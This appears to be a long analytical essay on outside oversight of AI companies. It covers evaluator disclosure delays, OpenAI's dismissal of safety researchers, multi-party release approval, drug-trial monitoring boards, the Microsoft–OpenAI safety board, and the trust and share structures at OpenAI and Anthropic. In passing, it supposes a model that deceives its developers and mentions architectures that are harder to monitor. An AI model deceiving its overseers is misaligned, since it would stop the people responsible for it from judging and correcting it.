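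Delaying publication can also be useful. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked in September that assessors give companies time to fix problems before publishing them. If an evaluator has found a way to steal model weights, publishing it immediately would help thieves. But if the finding is that a new model deceives its developers, the same delay could let the company release the model before the public knew. A fixed maximum delay, with exceptions only for flaws that outsiders could exploit, would address OpenAI's concern with less harm to everyone else.

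### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators with limited time depend on employees to tell them where to look. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over their handling of confidential information. News reports said they had allegedly shared some of it with an outside AI safety organization. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

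OpenAI's stated reason was "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had not then named the outside organization, and that nobody had publicly established what information that organization had received. Bloomberg had reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company can have good reasons to protect such information, even from people who care about safety.

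The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They did not believe they had exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies during the investigation, they wrote, but OpenAI was still developing them. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked with his managers, and understood that senior people supported the work.

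Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the company to remove it, but the company had not done so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about new model architectures that would be harder to monitor.

Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. Even if the researchers had shared safety concerns, the law might not have protected them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organization LawAI, explained that California protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government or within their company, but not those who disclose it to private organizations or the press. He thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to private organizations or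 the press, and withheld judgment on the dismissals.

Other employees may become more cautious even if OpenAI was right. An engineer who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs, but not exactly which rule they broke, has reason to tell evaluators less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations, and to keep Altman's promise of ongoing, employee-like access. Balesni later recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left, and that none of his colleagues could explain why they had to after Altman's public commitment.

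Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for categories of information it has ruled out. Under OpenAI's system of approved contacts, employees know whom they may talk to, which may keep them from breaking a rule by mistake. But an employee who has noticed something management missed may not be on the list, and an evaluator is unlikely to ask for someone it has never heard of.

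## Does requiring several parties to approve a release make it safer?

An evaluator working inside an AI company can warn the public about a model but can't stop the company from releasing it, whereas an approver can. Similarly, if a heater maker can't sell a heater until a testing laboratory, a retail chain and a fire officer have all signed a certificate, it can no longer decide doubtful cases alone. How much this protects buyers depends on the rules for signing and on what the three signers know when they sign.

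### Choosing the rules

If a company only has to consult the fire officer, it must listen to his objection but may still sell the heater. His objection can still carry weight if he puts it in writing, since a lawyer could produce the letter after a house burns down. If he has a veto, the company can't sell the heater until he agrees or someone replaces him.

Several approvers also need a rule for settling disagreements. If approval must be unanimous, one careful approver is enough to protect buyers. But any of the three can also withhold approval to get something unrelated to safety. The retail chain, for example, might refuse to sign until it gets a discount. A majority vote prevents any one approver from doing this, but the company then needs to persuade only two of them, and it will start with the two who are easiest to persuade.

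If an approver does nothing, American drug law lets a trial go ahead but keeps a new drug off the market. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. The stricter rule for sales makes sense because a drug on sale reaches far more people than one in an early trial.

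Approvers also differ in how much they see. Someone who gets all the thermometer readings can notice that two heaters are missing, while someone who gets only a two-page summary is mostly deciding whether to trust the person who wrote it.

### The arithmetic of three signatures

Suppose each of the three approvers passes an unsafe heater 30% of the time. If all three must approve and their mistakes are independent, an unsafe heater gets through 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

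Now suppose that half the time the three rely on the same company briefing, so that they are all right or all wrong together. The probability rises to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027, or about 0.16, six times as high. Adding approvers barely helps. Even with a hundred, the probability can't fall below 0.15, because half the time they all rely on the same briefing. Giving one of the three a heater to test for herself helps much more. If she never relies on the briefing, while the other two still do half the time, the probability falls to about 0.06.

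Vetoes also block safe products. If each of three approvers independently blocks 10% of safe heaters by mistake, all three pass a safe heater with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so together they block about 27%. The table compares this rule with others and assumes that a shared briefing causes shared mistakes about safe heaters too.

| Rule | Unsafe heaters released | Safe heaters blocked |
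|---|---|---|
| One approver | 30% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 22% | 3% |
| All three must approve | 3% | 27% |
| All three must approve, with a shared briefing half the time | 16% | 19% |

A majority vote releases fewer unsafe heaters and blocks fewer safe ones than a single approver does, though it still releases more than a fifth of the unsafe ones. Whether unanimity is worth requiring depends on how common and how harmful unsafe products are. If 10 designs in 100 are unsafe, three independent vetoes stop about three more of them than one approver would, but also block about 15 more of the 90 safe ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if an unsafe product could kill thousands of people, but not if it could only cause minor damage.

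These figures probably overstate how much the vetoes help. People may check less carefully when they know that others will check too. If that raised each approver's error rate from 30% to 50%, three independent approvers would release 12.5% of unsafe heaters instead of 2.7%. A company might also resubmit a rejected heater without changing it. If the approvers judged it afresh each time, then even with a 30% error rate, the chance of releasing an unsafe heater would grow from 2.7% to about 24% over ten attempts. On the other hand, a company that fixes a rejected heater may lose only a few months.

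### How outsiders watch over a drug trial

Drug companies have a long-established way of giving outsiders better evidence than they have themselves. In a large trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting the new drug and who is getting the alternative. The company sponsoring the trial doesn't know either, so it can't adjust the trial to suit the emerging results. But a trial can last for years, and someone has to check during that time whether the drug is killing people.

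A clinical trial's data monitoring board is a small group of physicians and statisticians who have no other role in the trial. A separate statistician uses the treatment codes to prepare tables of deaths and other events in each group. The board studies these tables in a closed session, then tells the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial, usually without revealing the results. The FDA's 2006 guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, describes these practices.

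The board and statistician often agree in advance on how large a difference should prompt them to recommend stopping. Without such a limit, frequent checks would cause false alarms. A harmless drug with a 5% chance of looking dangerous at a single check has about a 14% chance of looking dangerous at least once in five checks of the accumulating data, so the limit for each check has to be stricter than it would be for a single check.

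In a company's trial, the sponsor normally appoints and pays the board and can legally reject its advice in most cases. But advice to stop because patients are dying works much like a veto. A sponsor that ignored it would have to explain itself to regulators, the doctors running the trial and possibly a jury. The sponsor also doesn't see the results before the board gives its advice, so it can't spend months finding reasons to discount them.

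### Torcetrapib and Vioxx

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, would succeed its best-selling product, Lipitor. The company tested torcetrapib on about 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took Lipitor, and half also took torcetrapib. On November 30, 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib was one of the most important compounds of the generation.

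Two days later, Pfizer learned that the monitoring board had recommended stopping the trial. By then, 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 of those not taking it. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million. When the stock market next opened, the company lost roughly $21 billion in value. The drug had raised good cholesterol by 72%, as Pfizer had hoped, but the final count in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) was 93 deaths among patients taking it and 59 among the others.

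Pfizer might have stopped on its own if it had seen the same figures, because selling a drug it knew to be deadly would have brought ruinous lawsuits. But it could easily have found reasons to wait. About 1.1% of the patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 0.7% of the others, and the drug was changing cholesterol as intended. A gap of 31 deaths would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred trials, but a company with $800 million at stake might have asked for a few more months of data. The board had no such stake and saw the deaths by group, so Pfizer had no chance to talk itself into waiting.

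Merck's VIGOR trial had a monitoring board too. From 1999 to 2000, the trial compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 arthritis patients. In late 1999 the board saw that about twice as many patients on Vioxx as on naproxen had suffered serious heart problems or died. It let the trial continue and asked Merck to write a plan for analyzing the heart problems.

In 2006, National Public Radio reported that the board's chair and his wife had owned more than $70,000 of Merck stock, and that he had agreed to a paid consulting contract with Merck before the trial ended. A board without ties to Merck might have made the same decision. The trial was designed to measure stomach damage and had no placebo group, so the members couldn't tell whether Vioxx was harming hearts or naproxen was protecting them. But patients had to trust someone with a financial stake in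 Merck to resolve that doubt.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after the monitoring board for a different trial recommended stopping that trial. It compared Vioxx with a placebo, so nobody could attribute the difference in results to a protective effect of another drug.

### Who signs at Anthropic

Drug companies don't look at the evidence while outsiders study it, but AI companies produce the evidence about their own models, and other approvers usually start from the company's account of it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has an unusually detailed approval procedure.

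The company's experts draft the Risk Report, other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the decision. The policy names both as approvers but has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the internal criticism only after the decision.

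The report needs approval from both the board and the trust only if a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Requiring more approval in that case makes sense, because a company could justify almost anything by pointing to an equally careless rival.

But Anthropic needs that comparison only if it has already concluded that the absolute risk is high. If the chief executive and the officer wrongly conclude that the risk is low, they can approve the report themselves. The requirement for extra approval therefore applies only when executives recognize a serious danger and want to go ahead anyway. It did not apply to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, which rated the risks "very low" or "low" in all four areas it covered and justified continued development on that basis.

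Someone also has to judge how much the comparison with rivals mattered. GovAI wrote that the February version of the policy required the board and trust to approve a decision "partly based" on that comparison. Under the current version, the comparison can influence a decision without playing the "major role" that triggers approval, and the people making the decision are well placed to describe its influence as small.

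The extra approval applies to a periodic report, not to each new model, so it may come after the models in the report are released. Between reports, the policy has the officer approve relevant releases. It requires a published analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those already analyzed, but the board and the trust don't have to sign it.

The trust has gained some power to obtain information. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief it regularly. The trust could also request an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to Zvi, who thinks it should next time. For a full outside review, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The board and trust may therefore finish reading the report before they have an outside opinion. Anthropic says it will try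 to have reviews completed first and may later require this.

An outside review can also depend on information supplied by the company. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review of the August section on misalignment solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but could not independently check its facts. More people could have signed the February report without discovering the missing biological weapons filters, unless one of them had looked at the contractor platforms.

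Anthropic's procedure has advantages. Two people can act quickly in an emergency, and everyone knows whom to blame for a bad decision. The board can intervene once it learns of a decision, and the trust elects most of the board. However, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The board must also approve changes to the RSP itself, so it can veto any weakening of the rules. It must consult the trust first, but the trust can only advise.

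### The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board, so that both companies took part in reviewing models. Microsoft explained in 2023 that they did this before any law or outside commitment required it. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. The review included finding out what the model could do. By 2023 they had used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

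A second company can have its own engineers review a release, and it has its own reputation to protect. But Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and wanted to use its models to compete with Google in search. Both companies expected to profit from a release, so both were likely to err toward approving it, just as approvers who share a briefing are likely to make the same mistakes.

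In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. In a later letter to Sam Altman about OpenAI's safety record, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, note that Microsoft first denied the test and reversed itself after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, spoke out. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to a New Yorker investigation summarized in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Kokotajlo told The New York Times in 2024 that the joint board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the test.

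Microsoft had the model and was able to give users access to it without anyone's approval. A technical lock can make an approval rule harder to ignore. Web browsers, for example, reject certificates that haven't been logged. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for a similar control over its model weights. It would remove standing high-level access, require authorization from more than one party, and grant temporary access only with a justification and an employee's approval. A similar lock on new models would have forced Microsoft to seek approval before the test in India.

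The joint board's decisions also had to reach OpenAI's directors. In winter 2022, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to the reporter Keach Hagey, whose account *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the unapproved test in India. They could dismiss him, but they were relying on him to tell them what the joint board had decided. If the joint board had sent them its decisions directly, they could have noticed the discrepancy at once.

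It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews models. The two companies later published safety frameworks that leave final decisions to their own executives. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can still hold back a release, but it is a committee of OpenAI's own directors.

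## Can a trust or foundation keep a company to its mission?

The directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a release. In most companies, though, shareholders choose the directors, and shareholders earn more when the product goes on sale. A founder who worries about this can let people who earn nothing from the sale choose the directors instead.

The heater maker's founder could give one special share to three retired firefighters. It would pay no dividends and they could never sell it, but it would let them elect most of the directors. If the directors kept approving heaters that burned children, the firefighters could replace them. Whether this keeps the company to its mission would depend largely on who picks the firefighters' successors, who can cancel the special share, and who can go to court if the firefighters stop paying attention.

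### Votes without profits

Companies usually separate control from profit by issuing more than one class of share. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about a quarter of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about three-quarters of the votes, because its shares carry more votes than those the public can buy. A trust can hold such shares too. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee for neglecting them, but a purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so its founders have to name someone else who can enforce the trust.

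Becoming a public benefit corporation changes what directors must consider, but not who elects them. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This gives them some protection when they turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter, which was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk would moderate the site unfairly. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have weighed that concern.

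The directors could also have ignored the mission at little risk. As Anthropic pointed out in 2023, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, and the public benefit form doesn't change that. In a listed Delaware company, a shareholder needs 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue over how the directors balanced the mission against profit. A pension fund with enough shares could therefore sue an AI company's directors for neglecting a mission to benefit humanity, but most of the people that mission is meant to benefit could not. The fund would also struggle to win. According to a law paper summarized on LexBlog, such a diffuse mission gives a court no benchmark for judging the directors' balancing.

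A charity has a more useful enforcer in the state attorney general, who can sue if the directors abandon the charity's purpose. The attorney general doesn't need to own shares to sue and gains nothing from a product's release.

### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has the longest record of foundations controlling large businesses, including Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk. In 2018, Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his colleagues reported that foundation-owned companies survive longer, replace their managers less often and borrow less than other companies. Studies have generally found them about as profitable as other firms, which is surprising because the people who run them have less to gain personally from doing it well.

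Foundation-owned companies probably last longer partly because a founder is more likely to leave a foundation a sound business than a failing one. Those companies might have lasted longer under any owner. Researchers can compare firms of similar size and age, but they can't easily measure what the founder knew about the firm's prospects.

A company's long survival under a foundation is also weak evidence of whether the foundation would make it give up profit. Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey have controlling owners whose missions fit well with what other investors want, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Bosch and Patagonia also have mission-minded owners, but they have no outside investors. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission sharply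 conflicted with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Ben & Jerry's after the sale

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave most of the ice cream maker's board outside its control. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove a director from their group. These independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all staff reported.

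For two decades, Unilever and the independent directors settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors say they objected that this would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever then kept the factory open. If that is right, the contract worked as its drafters hoped, making Unilever accept a cost it would have preferred to avoid.

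In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's decided to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Israeli law did not let the local licensee, Avi Zinger, refuse to sell there while still selling in Israel, so the company announced that it would not renew his license. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added a promise to the announcement that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors did not control the company's website, so they had to go to NBC to disown the promise.

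At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the occupied territories, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever the next month and settled in December for $5 million, to go to human rights and humanitarian groups that their chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever refused her choices. An arbitrator found the first refusal reasonable, and the directors sued again in 2024 after another.

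Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years they had already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 the board consisted of two company appointees. Magnum has reportedly said it will appoint a new independent chair, who will choose new directors. The former directors have asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

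Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians caused "double trouble", hurting investors and bringing about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Their conclusion about the mission is hard to dispute, but the harm to investors is harder to measure. Unilever's shares fell by almost $10 billion in value soon after the announcement, but the company published disappointing results at about the same time.

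The story also fits nearly the opposite diagnosis, that the guardians were too weak. Their contract let them object to how others used the brand, but Unilever had the factories, the staff and the money, and Magnum found a way to rewrite the bylaws. If the courts let the new bylaws stand, the owner will have amended the promise with only a few months of bad press and some legal fees.

The wording of the mission made the disagreement worse. The sale documents listed priorities such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and described the mission as "progressive" and "nonpartisan". The directors believed the mission covered the occupied territories, while Fried and Reiter think it plainly did not. An AI company that promises to benefit humanity gives its guardians far more room for this kind of disagreement.

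### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had the power that Ben & Jerry's directors lacked. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose directors chose their own successors. In 2019, when donations could no longer pay for its research, it moved the work into a for-profit subsidiary that the charity's directors fully controlled. OpenAI capped investors' profits at a multiple of their investment, which it advised them to view "in the spirit of a donation".

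On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to press reports, they also worried that he was commercializing products too quickly. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, learned of the dismissal only minutes beforehand.

Investors immediately pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors resigned. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

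Altman returned within five days. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board. Several of the researchers most concerned with safety later left, some to start competing companies.

The directors' legal powers did not change during the week. They lost because they controlled a legal entity, while most of its value lay in employees who could leave together and had jobs available elsewhere. OpenAI had insulated its directors from the profit motive, but not its staff. Many employees held equity in the company, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* noted, and the dismissal threatened to make it worthless.

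Employees may not always defeat a board. These directors gave the staff very little explanation, and some employees might have stayed if they had seen evidence of a specific danger. Employees would also find it much easier to accept the holding back of one model than a new chief executive, so a guardian that can veto releases may find its power easier to use than one whose main power is dismissal.

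### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

OpenAI still needed investors, and capped profits deterred them. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes a May 2025 letter in which Altman told employees that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Some former employees objected and filed a brief in a California federal court, asking it to take the constraints of the original charity seriously.

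OpenAI could not restructure on its own, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervised the charity and could have gone to court to block the change. It reached agreements with both in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove every company director. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

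That last term is much stricter than the ordinary duty to strike a balance, and someone outside the company can enforce it. Private plaintiffs have been less successful. Elon Musk, a founder and early donor, sued OpenAI and its leaders, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly every director of the Foundation is also a director of OpenAI, so most of them would be judging their own work when they assessed whether the company was taking its mission seriously. The Foundation also held about a quarter of the company's shares after the restructuring, so unlike the three firefighters, it has a stake in the company and will have more to give away if OpenAI does well.

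Critics usually worry that OpenAI's directors will do too little. Fried agrees that they are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, since Altman selected the current board. But he argues that the 2025 terms constrain directors no more than the old ones did in 2023, and that a later board could again put the company at risk. He also told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general for easier terms when it tries to sell shares to the public.

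If OpenAI asks to change its commitments, the attorneys general will have to decide whether it has learned something that justifies the change or is giving in to temptation. They are better placed to refuse than directors the company helped choose, although a state may not want to antagonize a large employer.

### How Anthropic designed its trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI before the 2023 crisis and set up a more cautious arrangement. In 2023 the company gave special Class T stock to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. At first the trustees could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

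Anthropic justified the trust on economic grounds, arguing that the more a product harms or benefits the general public, the less reason there is to leave the choice of directors to investors. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that reflect how its conduct affects them, but the public has no contract with it and can't. Anthropic wanted the trust to make sure the company's leaders carefully evaluated future models for catastrophic risks, even if that meant competitors reached the market first. It did not expect the trust to interfere in everyday business.

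The company's board picked the first trustees. They included the heads of the RAND Corporation and two global health and development charities, along with Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Zvi, looking at the trust in 2026, thinks it still seems designed more for good governance than for AI safety. Such trustees may be able to spot a dishonest executive but less able to tell when a safety evaluation has missed something.

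Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the trust, describe its terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. Trustees must consult the chief executive and directors before appointing a new trustee. If the trustees neglect their purpose, the company can take them to court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The trust is supposed to restrain the company and these stockholders, so they are much more likely to sue trustees for being too strict than for being too lenient.

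After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel told them it could not. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust had no power to remove the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could still happen. Trustees who elect a majority of the directors can choose people willing to dismiss the chief executive, though this takes longer than a direct dismissal.

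Most changes to Anthropic's trust need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust or its powers without it. The required supermajority grows as the trust gains power. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong. Fried calls it a kill switch and approves of it, reasoning that trustees who know investors can remove them will back off before a fight becomes ruinous. But the trustees were appointed for exactly that situation, when safety has become expensive and investors are angry. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the failsafe makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

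### Seven founders and the seventh seat

The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in 2026, but one director, Jay Kreps, left in May. The trust had elected three of the six who remained. In the prospectus for its stock market listing that autumn, Anthropic set out a new structure with five classes of shares. The table draws on accounts by NDTV Profit and Zvi.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
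|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon, and a charitable fund | Almost nothing | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of the trust's directors | No |

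Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes, however many the public buys. Four founders can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined on general matters.

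Anthropic's board has seven seats. Boston 25 News reports that the trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Anthropic counts this seat when it describes the trust as electing a majority. If the trustees wanted directors who would replace Dario Amodei, they could install three without anyone's permission. A majority takes four, and the fourth would need the consent of the nominating committee, which includes his sister, Daniela Amodei.

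Stock exchange rules normally require a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but they exempt a company if one party controls the election of its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption, and the company used it to put its president on the committee.

The trust still has some leverage. If the seventh seat is empty, a three-to-three vote defeats a proposal, so the trust's directors could block anything that needs board approval, such as a weaker version of the company's safety framework. But they could not pass anything the founders opposed.

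Zvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which is plausible given the failsafe and the new share classes. Before the filing, CNA's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* reported that the employees' shares would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. If changing the trust is one of those issues, the founders would naturally look to the employees for support.

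Suppose, for illustration, that the failsafe required 75% of votes and the founders' 50.1% counted toward it. The founders would then need about half of the remaining votes to rewrite the trust. Even if all the public investors voted to remove the trustees, they could not reach 75% without the founders. Under those assumptions, the kill switch that Fried described in May, before the new share structure became public, would have passed from investors to the founders. How far this holds depends on which votes count toward the supermajority.

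Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company warns investors that it may pass up profitable opportunities for its purpose. Founders free of investor pressure may well delay a dangerous model when an ordinary board would not. But the structure binds investors much more tightly than founders, so it protects the public from impatient investors only while the founders remain careful. If the founders become reckless, the trust's three directors can object and sometimes block them, but the founders can outlast the directors.

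The trust gains power over the company when the founders leave. CNA reported that the founders' special voting power would last as long as three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares. Once that power ends, the board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. Zvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he expects this to happen well after the date by which the company thinks AI will have transformed the world. The trust may therefore gain its full powers only after the founders have made the decisions they created it for.

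## Does open release bind a company or only end its control?

Founders with 50.1% of the votes can change their minds about a technology that only their company has, but they have less power over one they have given away. The heater maker, for instance, could publish its drawings and let any factory build the heater.

If a company published the drawings for its heater, engineers elsewhere could build one and leave it on a carpet overnight to check the company's claims about the casing. Shops could buy the same heater from another factory if the company raised its prices or became careless. The company could never take the drawings back. These three effects don't always occur together. A company may publish drawings that no other factory can afford to use, or it may license one competitor for five years and then stop.

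### Why a chip maker might invite a competitor

Chip makers have long licensed competitors to make their designs, a practice called second-sourcing. Intel, for example, let AMD make the family of chips that IBM used in its first personal computer. A manufacturer that builds a product around one company's chip spends heavily on circuits and software that work with no other chip, so the chip maker can later raise the price.

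In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) showed that a monopolist can gain by committing to future competition when customers face large setup costs. Suppose 1,000 manufacturers could each use a new chip for two years. Each would have to spend $130 redesigning its product, then get $100 of value from the chip each year. Supplying one customer costs the chip maker $20 a year.

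By the second year the redesign is finished, so a monopolist will charge the full $100. A manufacturer that expects this must recover the $130 cost of the redesign in the first year, when the chip is worth only $100 to it. Even if the first year's chips were free, it would lose $30, so nobody adopts the chip and the chip maker earns nothing. The chip maker could promise a low second-year price, but that would be no more believable than the government's promise not to build levees.

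Now suppose the chip maker licenses a competitor from the second year, and competition holds the price to $50. Over two years each manufacturer gets $200 of value and pays $130 for the redesign and $50 for the second year's chips, so it will pay up to $20 for the first year's chips. The chip maker breaks even in the first year. In the second it sells to half the customers at a profit of $30 each, and earns $15,000.

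Farrell and Gallini also found that when setup costs are small, a monopolist can typically earn as much without committing to a price. If the redesign cost only $30, the chip maker could charge $70 in the first year and $100 in the second. It would earn $130,000 with no competitor, and granting a license would only reduce its sales.

Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, made a similar argument about quality. In Shepard's model, which draws partly on the semiconductor industry, a contract can fix the price but not the quality, so buyers don't believe a single supplier's promise to keep it high. Two suppliers have to compete on quality, which raises demand. The extra revenue can outweigh any added cost of having a second supplier.

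Both models deal with things that buyers care about. A computer maker that gets faulty chips can order from the other supplier. But an AI company's paying customers may be satisfied with its model even if it helps a stranger attack a hospital. A license also covers only the products it names. When Intel introduced its 386 chip in 1985, it refused to let AMD make the chip, and AMD did not sell its own version until 1991.

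### What happened when software companies changed course

An open-source license lets anyone copy, change and share a program's code. If users dislike what the owner does next, they can fork the program, which means taking the last open version and developing it separately.

The Swedish company that developed MySQL, a database behind many websites, published the code under an open-source license and also sold commercial licenses. Sun Microsystems bought the company in 2008, and a year later Oracle, which sold a competing database, agreed to buy Sun. Michael Widenius, one of MySQL's founders, feared what Oracle would do with the database and started a fork called MariaDB. Wikipedia switched to MariaDB in 2013.

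Widenius didn't think a fork was enough, so he campaigned against the sale. Only the copyright owner could sell commercial licenses to the original code, so MariaDB could attract MySQL's users but couldn't earn that income. Oracle reserves some features for paying customers, but it has kept publishing MySQL under an open-source license. Competition from MariaDB may be one reason. Another may be the public pledges Oracle made about MySQL while European regulators were reviewing the purchase.

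The American company HashiCorp stopped releasing new versions of its program Terraform as open source after nine years. Terraform lets engineers set up cloud servers by describing them in text files. In August 2023 HashiCorp announced that future versions would carry a license barring their use in competing products. Several firms that depended on Terraform copied the last open version and continued it as OpenTofu, hosted by the nonprofit Linux Foundation. They released a stable version in January 2024.

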